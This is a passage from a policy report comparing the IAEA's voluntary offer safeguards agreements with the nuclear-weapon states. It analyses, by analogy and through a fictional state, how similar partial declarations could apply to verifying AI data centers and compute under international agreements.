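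| United Kingdom | The United Kingdom, starting from all its facilities | Only what it excludes for national security reasons | Advance notice of both, and only for national security reasons | Ends if the United Kingdom leaves the treaty; otherwise six months' notice by either party, if it considers after consultation that the purpose can no longer be served |
| France | France, by designating nuclear material | Anything it does not designate | Advance notice of both, with no reason required | Six months' notice by France, Euratom or the IAEA, on the same ground as in the British agreement |
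| Russia | Russia, by designating peaceful facilities | Any facility it does not designate | Advance notice of both, except in exceptional circumstances | Same as the British agreement |
| China | China, by designating peaceful facilities | Any facility it does not designate | Advance notice of both, except in exceptional circumstances | Six months' notice by China or the IAEA, on the same ground as in the British agreement |

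The agreements differ most in what the state may leave off the list. China could leave out nearly all its power stations for commercial reasons, or for no reason, without breaching its agreement, whereas Britain and the United States need a national security reason for each exclusion.

A state with a broad list can still have loose rules on leaving it. The United States has one of the two broadest lists, yet in exceptional circumstances it can remove a selected facility without advance notice. France may list as little as it likes, but must give advance notice of every removal of a facility and every withdrawal of material. The British terms are the strictest overall, because Britain needs both a national security reason and advance notice. Russia and China have the loosest terms, because they choose what to list and, in exceptional circumstances, can also withdraw material from a selected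 facility without advance notice. The US agreement has no such exception for withdrawals, but this protects little because removing the whole facility would end safeguards on everything inside it.

The agreements also differ over listed facilities that the IAEA has not selected. In Britain and France, these facilities must still supply design information and accounting reports. The IAEA may also make ad hoc inspections there, for example to verify the first inventory report, but it can carry out routine inspections only at selected facilities. In Russia and China, only selected facilities report. The United States is in between, because the US protocol lets the IAEA require reports from listed facilities one at a time. A British listing therefore gives the IAEA much more information than a Chinese one, even if neither site ever receives a routine inspection.

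The British and French agreements let the state list parts of a facility, and the IAEA can select a part. The American, Russian and Chinese agreements cover only whole facilities. Russia's agreement has the same rule on equal procedures as the American one, but the IAEA's text of the Chinese agreement does not. In France, the IAEA works partly by verifying the findings of Euratom's inspectors, and it takes some independent measurements.

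A state that wants inspectors to leave rarely needs to terminate its agreement. France, Russia or China could remove almost every facility from its list while the agreement stayed in force, provided that it kept enough material under safeguards to meet its other promises. None of the five nuclear-weapon states made its listings permanent, unlike India, which later did so for its own list under a separate agreement.

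### What the IAEA cannot do

The IAEA cannot add a facility to any of the lists. If its staff saw an unlisted American fuel factory in a satellite photograph, they could ask the United States to list it, but they could not select or inspect it. The agreements do allow *special inspections*, which can include access to additional locations, when the IAEA considers its information inadequate for its responsibilities under the agreement. Those responsibilities concern material in selected facilities. In the American and British texts, access to additional locations also needs the state's agreement.

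The IAEA also has no practical way to contest an exclusion. France, Russia and China never promised to list everything, so their agreements give it no grounds to object. The American and British agreements do contain a test for exclusions, and they allow either party to take disputes over interpretation to arbitration, where the IAEA could in principle argue that a particular power station has no national security role. But the US government maintains that it alone decides eligibility, and the IAEA has no right to visit the site or demand records that might support its case.

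The IAEA also could not easily share its doubts with other governments, because all five agreements restrict what it may disclose. It may give its governing board specific information about how an agreement is working, but it needs a board decision and the state's consent to publish even a summary of the material under safeguards.

Finally, the IAEA cannot follow material that a state has withdrawn. Under the US agreement, if the factory sends 20 tonnes of fuel to an unlisted US site, the IAEA receives advance notice but has no right to learn what happens to the fuel after that. If the factory instead ships the fuel to a power station in Japan, the United States reports the transfer, and the IAEA records it and can note when safeguards resume there.

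## How many facilities has the IAEA inspected, and what do its conclusions cover?

The IAEA inspects about ten facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states combined. In 2018 the five had 417 facilities on their eligible lists, of which the IAEA had selected 11 and inspected nine. The IAEA's yearly conclusion about these states covers only the nuclear material under safeguards in the selected facilities. The conclusion would still be true if a state had moved some of that material out after giving notice.

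The 2018 figures are in the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), a restricted report to the agency's governing board that a law blog later posted online. The IAEA does not publish its inspection counts for individual nuclear-weapon states, so the counts for other years mostly come from the states themselves.

### The US record

The IAEA first inspected American plants in 1962, when it used three research reactors and a power reactor to test its procedures. Inspections under the voluntary offer agreement began in 1981. White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* describes two very different periods since then.

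From 1981 to 1990 the IAEA made 209 inspections at 14 facilities: six nuclear power stations, six fuel factories, a storage site and the short-lived Portsmouth centrifuge plant. Those 14 were less than 7% of the more than 200 facilities on the eligible list in 1980. The IAEA reached that many only because it rotated its selections, and at any one time it was inspecting just a few commercial plants.

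The second period began after the United States offered surplus weapons material for inspection in 1993. The next year the Department of Energy began opening storage vaults that held plutonium and highly enriched uranium it no longer needed for defense. The vaults were at Hanford in Washington State, Rocky Flats near Denver, the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a naval fuel plant in Lynchburg, Virginia. Such sites would normally stay off the list because of their military work, but the United States could open particular vaults without giving inspectors access to the rest of the site.

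A fifth site, K-Area Material Storage at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, later received the plutonium from Rocky Flats and Hanford. By 2017 the IAEA had made more than 600 inspections at these five sites, about three times as many as at 14 facilities in the 1980s. White-Horton and Lane give the total since 1981 as "over 700" in one place and between 700 and 1,000 in another. Their figures for the two periods add up to more than 800.

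Four of the five sites then left the list:

- **Rocky Flats** sent its last plutonium to K-Area in December 2002. The United States closed the site, took it off the list and added K-Area.
- **Lynchburg** finished diluting 50 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in June 2006, and the United States removed it from the list.
- **Hanford** had its last inspection in September 2007, and its plutonium also went to K-Area. The IAEA ended its selection in 2009 and the United States removed it from the list in 2010.
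- **Y-12** had its last inspection in April 2009. The IAEA ended its selection that year, and the United States removed it from the list in 2010.

In 2017 the list had about 300 facilities, and K-Area was the only one the IAEA inspected regularly. Inspectors visited it four times in 2018.

The surplus material is the part of the US record most relevant to weapons. The government had said it no longer needed certain plutonium and uranium for defense, and inspectors could check that this material was still where it should be. The assurance is strongest for the uranium at Lynchburg because, once diluted, it would have to be enriched again before anyone could use it in a weapon. The plutonium at K-Area is still plutonium, so the assurance lasts only while it stays under safeguards. None of these inspections could show how much weapons material the United States had kept.

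### Did the IAEA inspect Urenco USA?

Official accounts seem to conflict on whether the IAEA has inspected a commercial US plant in recent years. The NRC says the IAEA has not selected any NRC-licensed facility for inspection since 2010, but White-Horton and Lane report that it carried out two inspections at Urenco USA, the enrichment plant in New Mexico, in 2014 and 2015.

Both can be right, because the NRC's statement is about selection. Urenco USA is one of the four plants selected for reporting only, and the protocol on reporting lets inspectors visit such a plant to check its design information. The events of 2014 and 2015 were probably visits of this kind. White-Horton and Lane call the first one a "visit" in their summary and an inspection later.

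The NRC's tally also fits this reading. The NRC counts 12 licensed facilities that the IAEA has inspected since 1980, and the six power stations and six fuel factories inspected in the 1980s already make 12, so the NRC seems not to have counted Urenco. However, neither account describes what the inspectors did at Urenco, and the United States could have agreed to let them do more than check the design.

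If they were design visits, they did not verify the amount of uranium in the plant.

### Ten facilities in five states

The United States lists many eligible facilities, but the IAEA selects very few of them, and this contrast is the most extreme among the five nuclear-weapon states. The table combines the IAEA's 2018 figures with the 2024 selections reported in the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), which takes them from an annex to the IAEA's annual report.

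| State | Eligible facilities, 2018 | Selected, 2018 | Inspections, 2018 | Selected facilities, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 25 | 3 | 7 | Power reactor, enrichment plant |
| France | 17 | 3 | 19 | Fuel fabrication plant, reprocessing plant, enrichment plant |
| Russia | 22 | 1 | 1 | Storage site |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 3 | 39 | Enrichment plant, two storage sites |
| United States | 292 | 1 | 4 | Storage site |
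| Total | 417 | 11 | 70 | 10 |

The selections hardly change from year to year. An earlier list from the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace has the same facilities plus a Chinese research reactor, whose removal accounts for the drop from 11 to ten.

The share of listed facilities that the IAEA selects is a poor measure of how open a state is. In 2018, France had the highest share, at three out of 17, but it has more than 50 power reactors, so most of them cannot have been on its list. The United States had the lowest share, at one out of 292, largely because it lists almost its whole civil industry. If France had added 50 reactors to its list and the IAEA had selected none of them, France would have been offering more facilities for inspection, but its share would have fallen from 18% to 4%.

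The IAEA's entire inspection effort in Russia for the year was one inspection of one storage site, which took six person-days. In Iran, the IAEA made 385 inspections in 2018, more than five times as many as in all five nuclear-weapon states combined.

The IAEA selected only 11 facilities in 2018, but they held 17% of all the nuclear material under its safeguards worldwide, measured in *significant quantities* (8 kilograms each for plutonium). The total included 10,917 significant quantities of plutonium that was not in irradiated fuel, or about 87 tonnes.

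Inspectors also concentrated on the sites where weapons-usable material is, or could be, most accessible. Of the 70 inspections, 42 were at three enrichment plants, 26 were at four storage sites, and none were at power reactors. A verifier with a small budget can therefore cover a good deal of sensitive material by choosing sites well, provided the state has listed the sites that hold it. These figures do not show what share of each state's civil material is under safeguards, because they leave out the material at every other site.

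Euratom inspects some of the material that the IAEA does not. France says all its civil nuclear material is subject to Euratom's inspections, whether or not the IAEA has selected the facility. Britain had the same arrangement until it left Euratom.

More recent counts are available for France and Britain. The IAEA made ten inspections in France in 2024 and spent 61 person-days on them, about half of the 2018 effort. Britain's regulator reported 37 IAEA inspections for 2024, close to the 39 in 2018.

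The IAEA's reasons for selecting a facility have moved away from the commercial complaint that produced the offers. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* names three factors that it considers:

1. whether selecting the facility would meet a legal obligation from another of the state's agreements
2. whether inspectors would gain useful experience with new methods or equipment
3. whether checking material before the state exports it would make safeguards cheaper in the country receiving it.

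The third factor could justify inspecting an enrichment plant with foreign customers. For example, if inspectors verify and seal a cylinder of uranium before it leaves Britain, their colleagues may have less to do when it arrives at a fuel factory in another country. The statement does not mention the 1976 criteria of advanced design and sensitivity to competition. The current factors mostly help the IAEA do its work in other countries.

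### What the yearly conclusion covers

The IAEA reports to its board each year on every state where it applies safeguards. For 2024, it reached the same conclusion about all five nuclear-weapon states, and nearly every phrase in that conclusion narrows its scope.

The IAEA's conclusion covers "nuclear material in selected facilities". In 2018 it did not cover 406 of the 417 eligible facilities, or any facility that the five states had not listed, including their weapons plants.

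The next words, "to which safeguards had been applied", narrow the conclusion further. In Britain and France the IAEA can select part of a facility, so material in the rest of the building may be outside the conclusion. The IAEA can also apply safeguards at a facility without inspecting it that year. In 2018 it did not inspect two of the selected facilities, a power reactor and a fuel fabrication plant.

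The IAEA then concludes that this material either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards "as provided for in the agreements". Suppose a selected storage site holds 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. The state gives the required notice and sends 400 kilograms to an unlisted weapons plant. Inspectors then find all of the remaining 600 kilograms. The IAEA's conclusion would still be true, because the 400 kilograms left as the agreement allows, and its wording would be the same as in a year when nothing had left.

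The background section of the statement names the states where no withdrawals took place, so readers can identify the others by elimination. For 2018 the IAEA named France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which leaves China. For 2023 it named only France, Russia and the United Kingdom, which leaves China and the United States. It did not say how much material was withdrawn or where it went. The reason may well have been ordinary, since an enrichment plant exists to ship its product, and a delivery to an unlisted fuel factory in the same country would count as a withdrawal. But a reader of the statement cannot tell such a delivery from a transfer to a weapons program.

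The IAEA has changed the wording of the finding that supports its conclusion. For 2018 it found no indication of the "diversion" of material under safeguards, and for 2023 no indication of the "undeclared withdrawal from safeguards" of such material.

The newer wording is more accurate for these agreements. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, which a nuclear-weapon state may do if it follows the rules on withdrawal. Inspectors can detect only a breach of those rules, by comparing what is on site with the accounts and notices they have received. The conclusion stayed the same, so the change didn't give other states any more or less assurance.

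In both versions, the IAEA finds "no indication" of a breach. The value of that finding depends on how likely inspectors would have been to notice one. That chance may be high at a site with seals, cameras and frequent visits. The IAEA does not inspect unlisted sites or make findings about them.

### How the conclusion compares with others

The IAEA drew conclusions about 175 states for 2024, and those for the nuclear-weapon states are among the narrowest.

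| Agreements in force | States | What the IAEA concluded remained in peaceful activities |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared nuclear material |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared nuclear material |
| Agreements on particular items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | The material, facilities and other items under safeguards |
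| Voluntary offer agreement | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities, unless properly withdrawn |

The conclusion in the first row is called the *broader conclusion*. To reach it, the IAEA must find no sign that a state's declared material has left peaceful use, no sign of undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Because of the third finding, the conclusion covers whether the state's declarations are complete as well as correct.

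Reaching the broader conclusion can take many years. Morocco's Additional Protocol took effect in April 2011, but 2024 was the first year for which the IAEA drew the conclusion there. The IAEA can then inspect the state's declared sites less intensively. A state would usually need undeclared plants to turn diverted material into a weapon, so a state that has none has little reason to divert material from monitored sites. Under a voluntary offer agreement, however, more inspection of known sites cannot replace knowledge of the whole country.

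India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and accept safeguards only at particular facilities, so the IAEA's conclusion about them also covers only part of each country's nuclear industry. But this conclusion has no exception for withdrawals. The IAEA concludes that the items under safeguards at a reactor in Pakistan remained in peaceful activities, whereas it concludes that plutonium in South Carolina either remained in peaceful activities or was withdrawn according to the rules. A partial declaration can therefore support a firmer statement about the declared sites if the state gives up the freedom to remove things from them.

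The broader conclusion would be false for a nuclear-weapon state, however many inspections the IAEA carried out, because some of the state's nuclear material is in its weapons.

### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

As the case of Iraq showed in 1991, a state that must declare everything can still leave things out undetected if inspectors look only at what it has declared.

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the fuel for its research reactors. All the fuel was accounted for. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors did not enter. The IAEA learned the extent of the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council required it to open its sites.

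The inspectors were right about the declared fuel, but governments took their conclusion as evidence about Iraq as a whole. Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA (2018), cites North Korea as another such case in slides on the history of safeguards.

The IAEA already had legal authority to verify that a declaration under a comprehensive agreement was complete, but it lacked the tools to do so. Its inspectors had little information that might have led them to look beyond the declared facilities.

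Syria is a more recent example. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The IAEA assessed that it was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared, and for years Syria did not help to resolve the matter. In 2023 inspectors checked Syria's small declared research reactor near Damascus and found nothing wrong. The *Safeguards Statement for 2023* repeats the assessment of the Dair Alzour building and also concludes that Syria's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

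The two statements are consistent because the conclusion does not cover Dair Alzour. Syria has a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, and the IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that a state without one has no undeclared material or activities. In June 2025, after a change of government, Syria's interim president agreed to let inspectors visit Dair Alzour.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

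Under an Additional Protocol, a state must report on its stocks of nuclear material and on other matters, such as its nuclear research, manufacture of specialized equipment and exports. If inspectors find an inconsistency, they can ask to visit the location concerned, a power called *complementary access*. According to the IAEA, 144 states had such protocols in force by mid-2025, and 138 of those also had comprehensive agreements.

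The visits are a small part of the IAEA's fieldwork. In 2018 it made 183 worldwide, compared with 2,195 inspections. Much of the IAEA's other work takes place at its headquarters, where analysts check a state's declarations for inconsistencies with inspection results, satellite images, published research and information from other governments. For instance, a state might report no enrichment plant but employ a large team that publishes papers on centrifuge design. The analysts could ask the state to explain, and inspectors could then visit the team's laboratory.

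Iran is the best-known example of what this can find. While Iran provisionally applied the protocol, from January 2016 to February 2021, inspectors used complementary access at three places that Iran had not declared to the IAEA. They took surface samples, in which laboratories found uranium particles produced by human activity. At one, a warehouse in Turquzabad, the particles pointed to possible uranium conversion, a chemical step between mining and enrichment. Counting the material at Iran's declared plants could not have revealed this evidence.

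A verifier can be confident that a declaration was incomplete and still be unable to say how much is missing. In June 2025 the IAEA's board stated that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, including two that inspectors had sampled. The agency could not determine whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards. Iran rejected the allegations and said they relied on forged documents.

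### The nuclear-weapon states' own protocols

All five nuclear-weapon states also have Additional Protocols, which took effect between 2002 and 2009. Britain replaced its protocol at the end of 2020, after leaving Euratom. The IAEA uses these protocols to obtain information that could strengthen its conclusions about states with comprehensive agreements, not to close the gap left by the eligible lists. Most of the information concerns the five states' activities with other countries.

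Britain's protocol is narrower than the standard one for non-nuclear-weapon states. It mainly covers nuclear research and manufacturing linked to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and exports. A non-nuclear-weapon state with a standard protocol must report such research and manufacturing whether or not another country is involved.

Suppose a British company exports 500 pumps of a type used in enrichment plants, and Britain reports the sale. If the importing country has declared no plant that could use them, the IAEA has good reason to ask that country what the pumps are for. But if the company sells the same pumps to an unlisted plant in Britain, Britain has no export to report, and the IAEA has no foreign declaration to compare the sale with. The protocol therefore helps the IAEA look for a hidden plant abroad but doesn't help it learn about the unlisted British one.

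The five states' protocols differ more on access than on reporting. The US protocol has provisions on complementary access similar to those that non-nuclear-weapon states accept, but it lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance. France and Britain allow more limited access. The Chinese and Russian protocols do not provide for complementary access, so the IAEA can receive the two countries' declarations but has no right under the protocols to check them on site.

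In 2018 the five states sent the IAEA 77 declarations under their protocols, 27 of them from the United States. The IAEA used complementary access in these states twice that year, both times in France.

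## What would the same rules mean for data centers?

Most of the nuclear rules have a simple counterpart for data centers. A state can list sites, an outside body can choose which ones to inspect, and inspectors can count chips instead of weighing uranium. The rule on withdrawal fits badly because a state can move an AI training job to an unlisted site without moving any declared chips, whereas nuclear material has to leave a building before anyone can use it elsewhere.

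The table below is reasoning by analogy. No government has adopted these data-center rules, and nobody appears to have published a proposal for them.

| Subject | Nuclear rule | Data-center counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible list | The state lists civil nuclear facilities | The state lists AI data centers above an agreed size, each as a whole site |
| Exclusions | Britain and the United States may leave out facilities for national security reasons; China, France and Russia may leave out any facility | The state may leave out military data centers, or any data center it likes |
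| Selection | The IAEA chooses which listed facilities to inspect | An outside body chooses which listed data centers to inspect |
| Equal treatment | In the United States, similar firms get similar treatment | AI and cloud companies with similar sites get similar treatment |
| Design information | The operator describes the building and the route that material takes through it | The operator describes the buildings, the power supply and the network linking the chips |
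| Accounts | The operator reports its opening stock of material, then every change | The operator reports how many chips of each type it has, then deliveries, departures and failures |
| Reporting only | Some US plants send reports but get no routine inspections | Some data centers send chip counts but get no routine inspections |
| Removal | The state takes a facility off the list, usually after notice | The state takes a data center off the list, usually after notice |
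| Withdrawal | The state moves material to an unlisted site, usually after notice | The state moves chips to an unlisted site, or moves the computing job and leaves the chips |
| Yearly conclusion | Material under safeguards stayed in peaceful use or left as the agreement allows | Chips at selected sites stayed in permitted use or left as the agreement allows |

### What goes on the list

The US nuclear list starts from plants that already need a federal license. American data centers need no such license, so an agreement would first have to define which ones count. The usual answer is a size threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) mentions 10²⁰ operations per second as a figure that regulatory proposals use for a cluster of chips. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach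 that threshold.

A government might object that listing its data centers would show a rival what to spy on or target. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, answers that states have accepted riskier disclosures. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

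### One state, two lists

Suppose a fictional state, Norvia, has 20 large data centers with the computing capacity of 2 million H100s.

| Type of site | Sites | H100-equivalents at each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus | 3 | 400,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Commercial cloud | 6 | 80,000 | 480,000 |
| Older, smaller site | 9 | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| Military | 2 | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| All sites | 20 | | 2,000,000 |

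Under an "all except military" rule, which is close to the British and American terms, Norvia lists 18 sites. They hold 1.86 million H100-equivalents, so coverage is 93%.

Under a "those we designate" rule, which is close to the Chinese, French and Russian terms, Norvia also leaves out its three training campuses. It lists the other 15 sites, which hold 660,000 H100-equivalents, for coverage of 33%.

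The two lists differ far more in undeclared capacity than in the number of sites they cover. The first covers 18 of Norvia's 20 large data centers and leaves 140,000 H100-equivalents undeclared. The second covers 15 of the 20 and leaves 1.34 million undeclared, including the sites where Norvian companies train their largest models. If a minister announced only the number of sites, few listeners would notice much difference between the lists.

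A much shorter list could cover more compute than the 15-site one. If Norvia listed every site above the threshold of 100,000 H100s, only the three campuses would qualify, which are 15% of its sites but hold 60% of its compute.

The list also limits how much compute the outside body can cover by choosing sites well. If it can inspect only three data centers, it can choose the three campuses from the 18-site list and cover 60% of Norvia's compute. From the 15-site list, it can cover at most 12%, by choosing three cloud sites.

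### What counts as military?

The 93% figure depends on a narrow reading of "military", which is hard to defend for AI. A data center can answer customers' questions and train a model for the air force on the same chips on the same day, whereas a power station that supplies a city doesn't also assemble warheads. The American nuclear test of "direct national security significance" could exclude a commercial campus because of a single defense contract.

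Suppose Norvia's defense ministry rents a little capacity at each of the three training campuses, and the government then reclassifies all three as military. Norvia can now remove them from its list without breaking its promise to list everything except military sites. That leaves the same 15 sites it would have designated under the looser rule, and coverage falls to 33%.

A government that regarded advanced AI as a weapon in itself could leave data centers off its list even without the contracts. The commentary on the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that other agreements might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities because of the threats they could pose. In a voluntary offer, that label would justify leaving out every site that matters, though it would do little harm in a treaty that requires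 every large site to accept monitoring.

Negotiators could instead exclude only the data centers that the armed forces own and run. Other governments could check who owns a data center more easily than what it is used for, but Norvia would have to keep secret work off its commercial campuses or accept inspectors near that work. Negotiators could also exclude part of a campus, much as the United States opened only particular vaults at its weapons sites. Inspectors would then need to know that the excluded hall had no fast connection to the one they were visiting.

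### Who selects, and which companies bear the burden?

No international body has the job of inspecting data centers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would eventually try out inspections at only the largest clusters. Belfield expects the United States and its allies to be members, but not China, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to US controls on chip exports and fears of Chinese espionage. Such an agency could still select sites from an American list, but China, the state that would most want reassurance about American data centers, would have no say in the selection and little reason to trust the result.

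Any such body would have to be selective about which data centers it inspects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

Choosing which data centers to inspect would be easier in one respect than the IAEA's choice of nuclear plants. The IAEA's original criteria were designed to address commercial complaints, so they led to different plants than a concern about weapons would have. For data centers, commercial and security concerns mostly lead to the same sites, because the newest and largest campuses are where companies compete hardest and where they train the most powerful models.

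Inspections would burden the same few companies every time. The IAEA spread the burden by rotating among American factories that made similar fuel, but Norvia has only three training campuses, perhaps owned by two companies. Inspectors there might learn how a company connects its chips, how fully it uses them or who its customers are. Belfield notes that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it was concerned about trade secrets. To avoid similar opposition, Belfield suggests that inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring.

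Listed data centers could also lose customers, because a company that rents computing power and dislikes inspections can move to an unlisted one. An owner with only listed sites would lose that business. Under "those we designate", the government could cause this deliberately by listing foreign-owned sites and leaving a favored domestic company's sites off the list. The American nuclear agreement requires fairness in selecting and inspecting listed plants, which is enough when nearly every civil plant is listed. If the state can choose freely which data centers to list, the fairness rule would have to cover listing too.

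A data-center offer would also lack the original purpose of the nuclear offers, which was to even out burdens between countries. No treaty currently obliges any state to open its data centers, so Norvia would have no foreign burden to match. That would change if an AI treaty required full declarations from most states but let the leading AI powers choose which data centers to declare. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses the IAEA as a model for AI, counts the privileged position of the nuclear-armed states among the agency's weaknesses, and such a treaty would be open to the same criticism.

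### Sites that only report

At a reporting-only data center, as at an American fuel factory in that tier, no inspector would verify the amounts that the operator reports.

Unlike uranium, chips can respond to messages. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. A reporting-only data center could therefore provide better evidence than a reporting-only fuel factory, if someone had first confirmed that the answers come from the listed chips. The challenges would not reveal chips the operator had left out of its report.

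### Taking a site off the list

If Norvia's agreement, like the American one, set no minimum notice period, Norvia could remove a campus from its list a week before a three-month training run and put it back afterward. It could then truthfully say that the campus had been open to inspection for about nine months of the year.

A longer notice period would help, but it is hard to say how long it should be. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains that nuclear inspectors can base the frequency of their visits on "breakout time", the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI, because how computing power relates to what a model can do is poorly understood. If Norvia gives notice that it is taking its largest campus off the list, a government that receives the notice at least knows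 which site to ask about.

Coverage can also fall without any site being removed from the list. If Norvia builds new data centers with another 2 million H100-equivalents over the next few years and adds none of them to its list of 18, coverage falls from 93% to 47%. Norvia would have to list the new civilian sites under "all except military", but not under "those we designate". Nuclear power stations run for decades, so an old list of them stays informative, but Belfield points out that new generations of AI chips make earlier ones outdated in years or even months.

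### Moving the chips, or moving the job

Moving chips closely resembles withdrawing nuclear material. To send 10,000 chips from a selected campus to an unlisted site, Norvia would have to disconnect 1,250 servers, each holding eight chips, and truck them out. It would give notice and subtract the chips from its accounts. If it gave no notice, inspectors could find the shortfall by counting the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats tracking the location of chips as crucial because chips, like the uranium that the IAEA tracks, are necessary for the dangerous work.

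A developer can move a training run without moving any chips by pausing it at a listed campus, copying the half-trained model to an unlisted one and continuing there. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk drive. The files needed to resume training are several times larger but still easy to carry or send. The listed campus then takes on other work, so inspectors still find all 400,000 chips in their racks, running, and matching the accounts.

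If the nuclear rule were applied directly to data centers, Norvia would have withdrawn nothing and would owe nobody notice. The nuclear rule works because the material that inspectors count is also the material that goes into a bomb. At a data center, inspectors would count chips, but other governments are worried about the model. Computation, unlike nuclear work, also leaves no physical traces that inspectors could sample afterward, as AI Frontiers notes.

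An agreement could require notice when a large job leaves, but enforcing that would mean monitoring the computing as well as the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method, still under development, in which a verifier records a coded fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data center. The verifier can later ask the operator to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. This could reveal secret work at a listed site but not what happens to a model after it leaves, and the paper excludes undeclared computing elsewhere from its scope. Norvia could also avoid the notice requirement by starting the job at an unlisted site.

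A broad list cannot stop a state from moving a job to an unlisted site, but it can make the job take longer there. Suppose a training run takes three months on one of Norvia's 400,000-chip campuses. Under "all except military", the only unlisted sites are the two military ones. Even if Norvia could use both at full speed, the run would take almost nine months on their combined 140,000 H100-equivalents. Under "those we designate", the three campuses are unlisted, so the run still takes three months.

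### What published work says about IAEA tools

The most detailed study of how IAEA methods might carry over to AI is by Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, looked for a counterpart of each for AI models and for compute, and considered how feasible each would be technically, institutionally, politically and in the short term. Three of them get a longer discussion:

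- **A database of public information, rated high.** The IAEA automatically gathers news, trade announcements, scientific papers and other public material, which analysts then review. Independent researchers could build an AI version without permission from any state or company.
- **Voluntary reporting, rated medium.** States send the IAEA information beyond what they owe it, such as exports of uranium ore concentrate. In the AI version, companies would publish extra information, such as summaries of their compute use.
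- **Hardware inventories, rated low.** A nuclear plant must itemize all its nuclear material. A data center would similarly list its chips, servers, memory and networking equipment in a confidential report.

A partial declaration would depend most on the inventory, the tool with the lowest rating. Krawec rates it low because it needs a central authority with the power to make companies report. A voluntary offer would avoid part of that difficulty, since Norvia would make the promise and then use its own laws to get reports from Norvian companies. The offer would still need a body to receive and check those reports. The public database would always be incomplete, as Krawec acknowledges, but it could include data centers that a state had chosen not to list.

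No one appears to have examined voluntary offer agreements as a model for declaring data centers. Krawec mentions them once, in a list of the agreements a state can have with the IAEA, and places their details outside the study's scope. Researchers have instead drawn on other parts of nuclear history. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works, with precedents that range from the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Wasil's *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024) concentrates on enforcement, using the cases of Iran's nuclear program and chemical weapons in Syria and Russia. Baker's account of IAEA inspections covers comprehensive agreements and Additional Protocols.

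Baker makes an argument that could support a partial declaration. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Non-proliferation inspections, for example, began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a state. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI, with powers that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

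The voluntary offers show the risk that an incomplete system will stay incomplete. They lack the powers Baker asks for, since the IAEA cannot add a facility to any state's list. A partial compute declaration on the same terms would set a precedent for inspections but provide no way to extend them.

### What governments require or have agreed

None of the main government measures in force or under discussion in December 2026 involves a state declaring its AI data centers to another state.

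The closest existing rule is the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, which requires operators to report every year on data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. The reports go into a European database, and the public sees only aggregated figures. The directive exempts data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection, so it resembles Norvia's "all except military" rule. But it covers energy, water and similar matters, and does not require a count of AI chips. The information goes to an institution that the reporting country belongs to, not to a rival, and no foreign inspectors check it.

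Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report large computing clusters to the US government, including their location and computing power. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. While the order was in force, Belfield suggested that the United States and its allies collect such reports and share limited, aggregated information from them. Even under that proposal, other governments would have received totals rather than a list of sites they could ask to visit.

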